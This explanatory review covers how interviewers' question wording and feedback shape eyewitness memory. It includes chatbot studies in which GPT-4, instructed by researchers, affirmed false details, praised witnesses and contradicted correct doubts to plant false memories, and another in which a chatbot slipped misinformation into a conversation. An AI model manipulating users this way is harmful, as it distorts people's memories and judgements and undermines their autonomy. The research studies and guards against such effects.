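# How chatbots shape what users say through questions, framing and pressure, and what this means for user autonomy

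## How questions and framing shape what people say

Chatbots mostly answer questions, but they can also ask them. A chatbot can interview a witness or a job applicant, invite a user to say more about a bad day, or suggest what to talk about next. Whoever asks the questions has some influence over the answers. Psychologists studied this influence in human interviewers for decades before chatbots began asking questions, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work on eyewitnesses.

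Suppose an interviewer asks a man who saw a shop robbery, "What happened?" He answers that somebody in a helmet came in, there was shouting, and two customers dropped to the floor. The interviewer then asks, "What did the man with the gun do?" The witness has not mentioned a gun or said that the person in the helmet was a man, but the question presupposes both. He could object, but it is easier to describe what the person in the helmet did next. If he does that, anyone who later reads the transcript will see an answer that seems to confirm the robber was an armed man.

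An interviewer, human or machine, can shape an account (what a person reports about events, themselves or their opinions) in four ways. It chooses what to ask about, and may ask a witness about the gun but not the shouting. It also words the question, shows approval, doubt or no reaction to the answer, and decides what comes next, including when to stop. Together, these powers are called dialogue control. Two friends talking share this control, since either can change the subject, but a person in an interview has usually given most of it to the interviewer.

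### Question types and presupposition

An open question invites people to answer in their own words. A closed question, such as "Was he wearing a helmet?", offers a small set of answers, often just yes and no. A leading question suggests an answer by its wording or takes an unestablished fact for granted. These categories overlap. "What did the man with the gun do?" is open in form but also leading, because it takes the gun for granted.

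Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, defines a presupposition as a condition that must hold for a question to fit the situation. For example, asking how fast a car was going when it ran the stop sign presupposes that there was a stop sign. The word "the" can also presuppose that an object was there. In one experiment Loftus describes, 100 students watched a film of a car accident. Half then answered questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and half answered "Did you see the broken headlight?" The students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it had been in the film.

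Loftus then tested a false presupposition. She showed 150 students a videotape of an accident and asked half of them how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed the barn, although the video showed no barn. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the students who had read about the barn said they had seen one, against 2.7% of the others.

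Loftus then tested whether merely mentioning something, like the barn, has the same effect as presupposing it. Another 150 students took part, and the questions concerned five things that were missing from a film. One group answered direct questions ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), a second answered questions that presupposed the missing thing ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"), and a third answered neither. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The second group said yes to the missing things 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the first group and 8.4% for the third. The difference between the first and third groups was too small to rule out chance, while the presupposing questions had a much larger effect. Loftus's explanation is that these questions introduce information without drawing attention to it, as when someone is concentrating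 on estimating a car's speed and doesn't check whether there was a barn.

### Framing

A question can also influence the answer without containing anything false. Framing means presenting the same matter in words or an order that makes some features or answers more prominent. Loftus interviewed 40 people about their headaches, under the guise of market research. She asked some whether they got headaches "frequently" and others whether they got them "occasionally", and, if so, how often. The first group reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week and the second 0.7. When she asked how many other headache products they had tried, people given the examples "1? 2? 3?" reported 3.3 on average, while those given "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. These people were describing their own lives, as chatbot users mostly do, and there was no recording to check their answers against.

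Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, suggest that a single adverb can matter because listeners draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words. In a study they cite, people rated a basketball player as more valuable when he "makes 60%" of his free throws than when he "misses 40%". The two descriptions are equivalent, but a listener may reasonably suppose that the speaker chose "makes" because the player is better than average. People who knew professional basketball well showed no such effect, because they had their own standard for judging the player.

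### The "smashed" experiment

The best-known experiment on question wording varied a single verb. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of it and then answered questions, including one about how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students read "hit", and four other groups of nine each read a different verb. The average estimates were 31.8 mph for "contacted", 34.0 for "hit", 38.1 for "bumped", 39.3 for "collided" and 40.8 for "smashed".

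The actual speed had little effect on viewers' estimates. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds (one at 20 mph, one at 30 and two at 40), and the average estimate for each fell between 36 and 40 mph.

In a second experiment, 150 students watched the same film of a crash. Fifty answered the speed question worded with "smashed", fifty answered it worded with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. The average estimate was 10.46 mph in the "smashed" group and 8.00 mph in the "hit" group. Researchers often express such a gap in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around their average. The test result that Loftus and Palmer report implies an SD of about 6.15 mph within each group, so the gap of 2.46 mph is 0.4 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the "smashed" group gave a higher figure than about two thirds of the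 "hit" group. Using SDs allows rough comparison between effects measured on different scales, such as miles per hour and agreement with a political statement.

The effect of the verb on speed estimates is less certain than its fame suggests. Holmes and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,204 people and let chance decide which verb each person read. With large enough groups, this random assignment makes the groups alike on average in driving experience, attention and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause. Without random assignment, a researcher comparing the users of two chatbots cannot tell whether a difference comes from the chatbots or from the kinds of people who chose them.

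Holmes and colleagues found no overall difference between "smashed" and either "hit" or the much milder "contacted". They list three earlier studies that also failed to find the effect. In an analysis they had not planned, people who wrote shorter descriptions of the crash beforehand were more likely to be swayed by the verb, a finding they ask others to confirm. This would fit the basketball result, since a person with a fuller picture of the event has less need of the questioner's. They also used a single nine-second clip and did not bring people back a week later. Their result therefore counts against a reliable effect of one verb on speed estimates, but not against the barn result.

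### Changed reports and changed memories

When a student says 40 mph instead of 34, there are two possible explanations. The student may have been unsure and let the word "smashed" raise the estimate, without remembering the crash any differently. In that case, only the report has changed. Or the word may have changed the student's memory, so that they now picture a more violent crash, or their belief, so that they think it was violent without picturing it. We can't tell from the answer to the leading question which of these happened.

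The second possibility is plausible because of how memory works. Most psychologists hold that people store fragments of an event and reconstruct it when they remember, using general knowledge and anything they have learned since. Loftus and Palmer proposed that information from the event and information supplied afterwards merge over time, until the person can no longer tell which detail came from where. The misinformation effect is the change in a person's memory of an event after they receive false information about it. *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation* describes the usual experiment, in which participants see an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test.

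A delayed second test helps to tell a changed memory from a changed report. The researcher waits, then asks a neutral question, preferably about another detail that should also have changed if the memory did. A week after the second crash film, Loftus and Palmer asked all 150 students whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the fifty "smashed" students said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" students and six of those who had never been asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, the "smashed" group was still more likely to report glass, so the verb seems to have affected more than the speed estimates.

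This evidence is good but not conclusive. A student might remember the word "smashed" from the questionnaire and infer that there was probably broken glass. Loftus addressed a similar concern with a film in which eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Her first questionnaire mentioned either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the "four" group recalled 6.40 demonstrators on average and the "twelve" group recalled 8.85. Most people did not repeat the number they had read, and when she excluded those who did, the averages still differed, at 6.67 and 8.50. This suggests that the number influenced even people who did not repeat it.

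If people drop a false detail after being warned that some of what they heard was wrong, they probably still had some way to tell it from what they saw. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, tested 309 people and found that a warning given after the misinformation made them less likely to endorse it on a recognition test. But *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reviewing earlier work, concludes that warnings rarely remove the effect altogether. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, participants who had received misinformation made more errors in free recall at a retest than at the first test, so a single early test can miss some of the effect.

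The way a chatbot asks questions may also affect people's judgements without affecting how accurately they report facts. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and wrote a witness statement with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. For some of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask open-ended follow-up questions, such as "What color was the vehicle?", and avoid leading ones, such as "Was the vehicle red?" The rest used GPT-4 without these instructions. An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on the facts, but those who had used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly. This difference may well be chance, since the study was small and only one of four measures of interpretation showed it, but it is a reason to measure opinions as well as facts.

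### The limits of open questions

Asking only "What happened?" avoids leading people, but their free answers leave a lot out. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026), in *Enhancing police interviews*, showed 198 adults a silent video in which a man leaves a pub, reverses his car into a jogger and drives off. The participants then had five minutes to type everything they remembered. They scored an average of 14.2 out of 60 on the researchers' list of details. Each account also contained about two and a half distorted or made-up details. Several people reported a dog, a child or a game of football that was not in the video, although nobody had suggested these to them.

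The participants then answered twenty specific questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. Ten were what Cooke and Wheatcroft call non-directive leading questions, such as "Was the jogger wearing a bracelet?", which many people would call closed questions. The other ten were directive questions, which pressed for an answer, such as "The onlooker didn't call for help, did he?" On average, people answered 7.13 of the non-directive questions correctly and 6.15 of the directive ones. But they were slightly more confident in their answers to the directive questions, scoring 41.1 out of 60 for confidence, compared with 38.6 for the non-directive ones.

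Lower accuracy with higher confidence is a problem in a witness because jurors tend to believe confident people. However, these figures don't support a firm conclusion. Cooke and Wheatcroft compared age groups and ways of preparing the witness, but did not test the two kinds of question against each other. They conclude that directive questions did not reduce accuracy, but their design could not really settle that. They don't describe swapping which details each kind of question asked about, so the directive questions may have concerned harder details. Six participants later got in touch to ask whether the wording of the directive questions was a mistake.

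### Reactions, order and stopping

Confirming feedback is a reply that tells a speaker their answer was right or valuable. Rich et al. studied an extreme case in which an interviewer made participants invent answers about events they had never witnessed. Some then heard a confirming reply, such as "that's right!", and others heard a neutral one. A week later, when asked to describe in their own words what they had witnessed, the participants who had heard confirmation included more of their own inventions. They did so even though they had known at the time that they were making things up, and even after the researchers warned them that the interview had been misleading. Chatbots readily give approving replies, and they have since played the interviewer in similar experiments, including one with an AI police interviewer.

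The order of questions also affects answers. When Holmes and colleagues asked about the severity of the crash before asking about speed, people rated it as more severe than when the speed question came first. This is another reason to begin with an open question, which gets the witness's own version on record before the interviewer has supplied any words. An interviewer who keeps asking after "I don't know" invites a guess. Stopping at the first useful answer is also a problem, because the witness may have been about to qualify it.

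### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

Influencing what people say is not wrong in itself. A doctor who asks "How often do you miss a dose?" presupposes that the patient misses doses, which may make missed doses easier to admit. We need some terms to distinguish such cases from worse ones.

Persuasion is an attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. It is open if the other person can tell it is happening, and covert if not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users toward choices that benefit the provider but go against the users' own intentions or interests, such as a cancel button that takes five screens to reach.

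Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and act for reasons that they recognise and endorse as their own. The witness in the shop is hard to judge by that definition. If he comes to remember a gun, he will testify to it because he believes he saw it. He will fully endorse that reason, but he will be wrong about where it came from.

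## An AI police interviewer that asked misleading questions

Loftus used a questionnaire to plant the false memory of a barn, but a questionnaire can't respond to what people write. She and researchers at the MIT Media Lab later tested a chatbot that could. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), they showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery, asked most of them misleading questions, and tested everyone's memory the same day and a week later. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. At the time, the researchers said the effect of such conversations on memory was unexplored, and later studies of chatbots and witnesses build on their work.

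### The set-up

The researchers recruited people online and told them the study was about what happens when people watch video coverage of a crime. Participants watched two and a half minutes of silent footage from a shop's security camera and could not pause it. They then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes, to separate the video from the questions. After that, the researchers randomly assigned fifty people to each of four groups.

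The control group had no interview. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which presupposed something false. The other two groups typed their answers to what the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. The scripted chatbot asked the same 25 questions one at a time and moved on to the next whatever the person answered. The generative chatbot asked the same questions but used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. GPT-4 controlled only these comments, not the choice of questions, their wording or when the interview ended.

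The five false details were a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. After another short filler task, everyone answered 25 new questions about the video on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Five of these asked about the false details, and any answer above 4 to one of the five counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again.

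### The robbers' car

The robbers in the video arrive on foot, but one of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car". It works like the question about the barn. A person who remembers a camera, or guesses that there must have been one, answers yes and has no particular reason to think about the car.

In the survey and with the scripted chatbot, the car didn't come up again until the memory test. The generative chatbot told one participant who answered yes that this was correct and that there had indeed been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car. It added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, that this could be key evidence, and that the participant's attention to the detail was "commendable". By then the participant had read about the car three times,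 although the praise was for noticing the camera. The later memory test asked directly, "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?"

GPT-4 wrote this way because the researchers had told it to. They asked it to assess each answer in no more than 60 words, using phrases such as "in line with the evidence" when someone went along with a false detail and "not consistent with what most people said" when someone contradicted one. They also encouraged it to stress how important particular details were and to add its own observations.

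GPT-4 therefore pushed back when people doubted a false detail. Another question mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although none of the robbers had one, and a participant replied that they weren't sure there was such a robber. GPT-4 answered that this did not match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed it. The last two remarks gave the participant a reason to discount their own correct memory. In the memory test, this participant reported having seen a tattoo.

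Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy may explain the exchange about the car, but it can't explain the one about the tattoo, in which the chatbot disagreed with a user who had good reason to be unsure. In both exchanges, the chatbot affirmed the false detail, as its instructions required.

### What people remembered

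The table gives the average number of false memories per person, also shown as a percentage of the five possible. It also gives the researchers' confidence score, which runs from 0 to 3.

| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence, same day | Confidence, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no interview) | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
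| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) | 1.02 | 1.12 |

On the first day, people who talked with the generative chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group and about 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The gap was roughly 1.2 standard deviations from the control group, 0.7 from the survey group and 0.4 from the scripted chatbot's group.

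The difference between the two chatbots is the least secure of these findings. Comparing four groups in pairs takes six comparisons, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one difference will look real by chance. The results section reports a fairly lenient correction for this, which gives a probability of 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The methods section names a stricter correction, under which the probability would exceed that limit. But the researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so they did not pick it out after seeing the data.

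The 36.4% figure is a share of answers, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled. Fifty people answered five questions each, and 91 of the 250 answers counted as false memories. Those 91 could have come from as few as 19 people or from all fifty. The MIT Media Lab's own summary of the work describes the figure correctly. Flam's newspaper column, *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, reported that about a third of the people who got misleading questions recalled the car, but the paper's averages cover all five details together and don't show how many people accepted any one of them.

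Not all 91 answers can be attributed to the interview either. The control group, which had no interview, gave 27 such answers out of 250, perhaps because a robber with a backpack or a brown hoodie is easy to imagine. The interview with the generative chatbot therefore raised the rate of such answers by about 26 percentage points.

### A week later

The generative chatbot's group had almost exactly as many false memories after a week as on the first day. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from a chatbot may be unusually stable. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the same week, so the generative chatbot's group went from having about 3.4 times as many as the control group to 1.8 times as many. That difference was still statistically significant, but the generative chatbot's group no longer had significantly more false memories than the survey group or the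 scripted chatbot's group.

The first memory test is a likely reason why people who had no interview came to remember things that weren't there. Its questions mentioned a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo, none of which had been mentioned to the control group before. Chan and colleagues suggest that, as time passes, people lose track of whether a detail came from the event, from a suggestion or from their own imagination. Direct questions about missing things may have had a similar effect in Loftus's school bus experiment, although the difference there could have been chance. If the memory test did lead people to remember these details, the control group was no longer a group without suggestions by the second session, and the fall in the ratio partly reflects that. Finding out would have required a fifth group, tested only once.

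The first day's test also can't show whether participants' memories had changed or only their answers. Someone who has just read that the records show a tattoo may answer "yes" because they defer to the records. The results after a week make it less likely that this explains the whole effect. However, nobody told the participants before the second test that the chatbot had been wrong, so some may still have been relying on what it told them.

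### How sure people were

The confidence scores seem to show that the generative chatbot made people surer of their false memories as well as giving them more. On the first day, all three groups that got misleading questions scored significantly higher than the control group and did not differ significantly from one another. After a week, only the generative chatbot's group still scored higher than the control group. It also scored higher than the scripted chatbot's group, but its difference from the survey group just missed significance.

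But the score combines how confident people were with how many had a false memory. The researchers calculated it by subtracting 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so each false memory scores 1, 2 or 3. A group average of 0.48 is possible only if people without a false memory were counted as zeros. The average therefore rises when more people in a group have a false memory, even if none of them is any surer. Some of the apparent gain in confidence may just reflect the larger number of false memories.

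Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups on the first day, ranging from 2.14 to 2.28, so there is no sign that the misleading questions made people doubt their memory of the robbery in general. People also had no obvious way to notice that some of their memories were false, since they had some confidence in the false details and were as sure of the true ones as before.

Chan and colleagues also looked at who was more susceptible. They had expected age, gender and education to matter, but none had a detectable effect. People with less experience of chatbots had more false memories, and so did people with more experience of AI in general and people with a stronger interest in crime investigations. The first two findings are hard to reconcile, because people with more experience of AI presumably tend to have more experience of chatbots too. The analysis also tested 16 characteristics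 at once, which makes chance findings more likely, so all three associations are tentative and need testing in further studies.

### AI or confirming feedback?

The experiment can't establish that the large language model caused the effect, although the paper's title attributes it to conversational AI powered by such models. The generative chatbot differed from the scripted one in several ways at once. It told people they were right, repeated the false detail, embellished it, praised them, appealed to evidence and to other witnesses, and contradicted those who disagreed. A human interviewer could do all of this, and a scripted chatbot could do most of it. Separating the effect of the language model from that of the feedback would have required a scripted chatbot with prewritten confirming replies, or a GPT-4 interviewer that replied neutrally.

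The scripted chatbot and the survey asked the same questions, and neither commented on the answers, but only the chatbot presented itself as a police interviewer and asked the questions one at a time. Its group had slightly more false memories, 1.34 against 1.08, a difference well within the range of chance. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually too small to detect with fifty people in each group. The chat format could therefore still have a small effect, though a large one is unlikely.

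Confirmation from a human interviewer can also have this effect. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues, 2001), adults watched a video of an event, and an interviewer then met them face to face and forced them to make up answers about things they had not seen. The interviewer told them that some of their invented answers were correct, and responded to others only by saying "O.K." and repeating the answer. A week later, people had false memories of things they had knowingly invented, and had more of them for the answers the interviewer had confirmed.

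This design separates the effect of confirming an answer from the effect of repeating it, which Chan and colleagues' design did not. The interviewer repeated the answer in both cases, and each participant received both kinds of feedback. Repetition and differences between groups of people therefore can't explain the difference, which leaves confirmation as the explanation. The later experiments by Rich et al. extended the finding to people's descriptions of an event in their own words. This is a harder test than Chan and colleagues', in which participants only had to agree that they had seen something the question named.

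The human interviewers in these studies confirmed details that the witnesses had made up, while the police chatbot confirmed details that its own questions had introduced. People who invent an answer know at the time that they are inventing it, but someone answering a question about a camera may not notice that they have also accepted the question's assumption that there was a car. The chatbot's method could therefore be more effective, but no study has compared the two directly.

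Most plausibly, confirming feedback caused much of the effect, and GPT-4 supplied that feedback fluently. The language model still had a practical role, because a programmer can script "That's correct" in advance but would find it much harder to script a reply that builds on whatever a particular witness typed. A language model can write such replies for any number of witnesses at very little cost.

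Chan and colleagues also suggest that people may have given the chatbot's words extra weight because they saw it as an authority. Their data offer little support for this, since people who rated the AI as more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories. Shao (2026), in *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory*, found a similar pattern with ordinary interviewers. In three studies, people learned a short story and then answered questions about it, some of which stated or implied something false. Participants thought less well of interviewers whose questions stated falsehoods outright, but they still took on the false details. How competent, sociable or moral they judged the interviewer to be had no relation to their own accuracy. If this holds for chatbots, telling witnesses to be wary of an AI interviewer may do little good by itself.

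### Misinformation in a conversation about an article

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a second experiment by largely the same team, tested whether a conversation misleads people more than a text does. The researchers gave 180 people an article to read, then divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The last two discussed the article with a chatbot, which was also honest for one group and misleading for the other.

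According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, each person read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. The AI was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and its misleading versions mixed false points in with accurate ones. Each group had 36 people. Afterwards, they answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had, and five were the planted falsehoods.

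People who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group. Those who read the misleading summary had slightly more than the control group and the honest groups. The researchers describe this difference as an increase in their abstract, but Hedrih says it was too small to rule out chance. According to an unsigned blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers*, the misleading chatbot group had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group.

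The design fills one of the gaps in the police experiment by comparing honest and misleading versions of the same model. People remembered more falsehoods after the misleading conversation than after the honest one, so talking with a chatbot can't have been the only cause. The false content also had more effect in a conversation than in a summary.

The reason is less clear. The blog post gives an example from a conversation about shoplifting. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were really a pretext for paying for surveillance, then asked what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. The question treats the surveillance as background, and the user has to think about it briefly to give an opinion. This is the presupposition technique again, but in an open question and without confirming feedback. But conversations may also have taken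 longer than summaries, or returned to the same falsehood several times, and either could produce the same result.

Unlike the police interviewer, the misleading chatbot also reduced how much people remembered correctly. People who used it recognised fewer of the points that were in the article than any other group did, and they were less confident about those points than people in the honest groups. Flam quotes Pataranutaporn on why such effects are hard to notice: "People don't usually question their own memory."

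A false memory also means something different in this experiment, where participants had to say whether a point had been in the article. A person who said yes to the surveillance story may have forgotten that it came from the chatbot, without believing it. That error still matters, because people often judge a claim by where they think they read it, but it is smaller than falsely remembering that a robber had a tattoo. Participants were also tested soon after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the error lasts.

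### Chatbots without instructions to mislead

In both experiments, the researchers told the model to mislead people. The results show what a chatbot can do to a witness's memory when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do the same by accident. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published repeat of the police interview, either by an independent team or with a current model.

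An honest chatbot could also ask misleading questions unintentionally. Suppose a police force gives a chatbot the case file and asks it to tell witnesses when their answers match the evidence. If the file wrongly says that the robbers came by car, the chatbot will ask about the car and tell witnesses who mention it that their answer matches the evidence. Human interviewers make the same mistake when they are sure of a wrong theory. No one has tested how current models behave in this situation, including whether they would keep unconfirmed details out of their questions.

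The closest test of a model without misleading instructions is the robbery study by Zhou and colleagues, where telling the model to ask open questions made no difference to factual accuracy. That is mildly reassuring, but every participant used GPT-4, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have remembered more or less by writing alone. One participant who had used the version with open questions later described a "shooter" and "his gun", although the video doesn't clearly show a weapon. Anybody might have inferred a gun from the helmet and the people falling to the floor, even without a chatbot.

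Participants in the study could choose how to use the tool. Some wrote their own statement and asked GPT-4 to tidy the language, and others submitted a statement that GPT-4 had written in full. In the second case, the model's wording becomes the witness's official account, which the witness may reread before testifying. Among people who used the ordinary version, those who felt they understood the event more clearly also rated GPT-4's output as more accurate. Their sense of clarity was not significantly linked to how much they actually remembered, though it was among people who used the version with open questions. These patterns come from groups of 13 and 15 people, so they may not hold in a larger study.

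AI can also expose witnesses to errors without questioning them, because police increasingly use it to draft incident reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. Those whose report contained errors remembered the incident less accurately and also judged it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards, actively checking the report for errors and watching footage from an officer's body camera, largely removed these effects. Unlike a general warning, they gave people something specific to do or to compare the report with.

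A chatbot interviewer can also improve a witness's memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person if a chatbot had first taken a brief account from them.

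## Interview chatbots designed to protect a witness's memory

The designers of ChatCharlie and similar chatbots could draw on a safe way of questioning witnesses that psychologists had spent decades developing for police officers. Its best-known form is the cognitive interview.

### The cognitive interview

The American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman devised the cognitive interview for cooperative witnesses. Suppose a trained officer uses it with the man who saw the shop robbery. She greets him, talks with him to put him at ease, and tells him not to guess and to say if he can't remember something or doesn't understand a question. She then asks him to imagine himself back in the shop and recall where he was standing, what he could hear and how he felt. Then she asks him to tell her everything, including details that seem trivial or that he only partly remembers, and she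 doesn't interrupt.

When the witness has finished, the interviewer asks about things he has already mentioned, starting with open questions such as "You said someone came in wearing a helmet. Can you tell me more about that person?" She asks closed questions only for details she still needs. In two further steps of the original method, which interviewers can leave out, the witness recounts the events in a different order and then describes them from someone else's position. In one comparison, picturing the scene and reporting everything worked better together than any single technique alone.

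Picturing the scene helps because people store an event together with its surroundings, and remembering one can bring back the other. The uninterrupted account, known as free recall, helps because the witness decides what to report and can leave out whatever he isn't sure of, whereas a direct question presses him for an answer. He also can't pick up a false detail from an interviewer who hasn't yet said anything about the robbery. The officer gives up much of her dialogue control while he talks.

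*Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites a review in which cognitive interviews drew up to 40% more information from witnesses than standard police interviews, with no loss of accuracy. But a full cognitive interview takes a long time, and many interviewers interrupt too soon. Studies cited in the paper found that interviewers wait an average of two to ten seconds before interrupting.

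Police have often used a very different method, accusatory interviewing, in which an officer starts with a belief about what happened and presses the other person to confirm it. Milne and May, two forensic psychologists writing in The Conversation in 2026, describe a 1992 study of more than 600 interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely made assumptions and looked for confirmation. This approach sometimes led innocent people to confess, and it also shaped what witnesses said. In information-gathering interviewing, the officer first asks for a full account and treats the police theory as something the account might contradict. Official guidance in England and Wales now favours this approach for witnesses. The police chatbot that Chan and colleagues tested told people whether their answers fitted the evidence, so it had more in common with accusatory interviewing.

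### A chatbot that follows up the witness's own words

Before ChatGPT existed, Minhas, Elphick and Shaw built a chatbot around parts of the cognitive interview. It gives the ground rules, asks users to picture the scene and their feelings at the time, and invites them to report everything. Language software then picks out key words in their answers and asks about them, as in "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." These follow-ups can sound odd if the software picks the wrong word. But because they repeat something the witness has said, they are unlikely to introduce a detail the witness never mentioned, such as a gun or a barn.

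To test the chatbot, the researchers showed people a video in which a man presses a female colleague for a date and hints that he could help her get promoted. After a short filler task, each person typed a report as though they were the woman, using one of four randomly assigned tools. The first asked a single open question. The second, a questionnaire, added a list of general follow-up questions. The third, a basic chatbot, asked those same questions one at a time. The fourth was the full chatbot, which asked tailored follow-ups. The analysis covered 127 people.

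People correctly reported an average of 14.2 out of 51 details with the single question, 15.8 with the basic chatbot, 16.7 with the questionnaire and 17.9 with the full chatbot. Only the difference between the full chatbot and the single question was statistically significant. People who used the full chatbot also gave an average of 4.1 details from a separate list of 14 extra details, such as descriptions of people and the setting, while no other group averaged more than 2.

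The single open question led to slightly fewer incorrect details on average than the full chatbot (1.2 against 1.5), although Minhas and colleagues conclude that the full chatbot led to the fewest. The questionnaire led to the most, at 2.4. Tailored follow-ups therefore seem to help people describe more without many extra mistakes, as one would expect from the cognitive interview. The chat format made less difference, since the basic chatbot did no better than the questionnaire on correct details.

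The experiment didn't include a human interviewer or retest participants later, so it can't show whether using the chatbot preserved their memories. The company All Turtles funded the work, and one of the three researchers had co-created Spot, a commercial chatbot for reporting workplace harassment. Spot drew partly on the results. The researchers disclosed the funding and the connection to Spot, and they registered the study in advance.

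### ChatCharlie

ChatCharlie has a narrower purpose. Dando and Adam designed it for situations in which witnesses may not get to give police a brief first account because no officer is free or there are too many witnesses. Police in England and Wales often take these accounts at or near the scene, so they can look for offenders and secure evidence quickly, and hold a longer interview later. The College of Policing, the professional body for officers there, publishes a protocol for first accounts.

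The chatbot follows the College's protocol fairly closely. It gives ground rules, invites an open account, and then asks about the event, the people and the surroundings, using closed and forced-choice questions where these seem appropriate. It spaces out its messages to avoid overwhelming the witness, and it reassures them about confidentiality. It doesn't try to build rapport, because Dando and Adam thought people would find a chatbot's friendliness false. They mention an AI version only as a future possibility, so the current one is closer to Chan and colleagues' scripted chatbot than to their generative one.

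Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of two people robbing a small shop. The researchers randomly assigned thirty to give a first account to the chatbot ChatCharlie within ten minutes, thirty to give one to a person, and thirty to give none. The two groups' accounts were about equally good, averaging 37 correct details with the chatbot and 39.5 with the human interviewers.

A week later, Adam interviewed all ninety face to face. She first asked for free recall, then asked more specific questions. The table shows the average results for the whole interview. An error is a real detail reported incorrectly, such as the wrong colour for a jacket, while an invented detail matches nothing in the film.

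| First account | Correct details (out of 111) | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had used ChatCharlie recalled about 48% more correct details than people who had given no first account, and those who had spoken to a person recalled 37% more. Both effects are large, at roughly 1.3 and 1.1 standard deviations. The difference between the chatbot and the human interviewers could be due to chance, and with thirty people in each group, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate advantage for either.

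The benefit probably comes from retrieval practice. Recalling an event soon afterwards tends to make the memory more stable, and typing answers to a chatbot seems to work about as well for this as talking. The first account may also have helped by showing people which kinds of detail an interviewer would want. A printed form might offer the same benefit. One such form, the Self-Administered Interview, has improved later recall in other studies, but Dando and Adam didn't compare ChatCharlie with it.

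The first account's effect on mistakes is less clear. Dando and Adam write that both groups who gave one invented fewer details than the control group, but in their table the control group invented the fewest. Their significance tests fit the table's averages only if two of the groups were mixed up, and it isn't clear whether the table or the text is wrong. Inventions were rare in all three groups, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result, but it leaves the claim that early accounts reduce invention without clear support. When asked specific questions in the later interview, the ChatCharlie group made more errors than those who had first spoken to a person, though no more than the control group.

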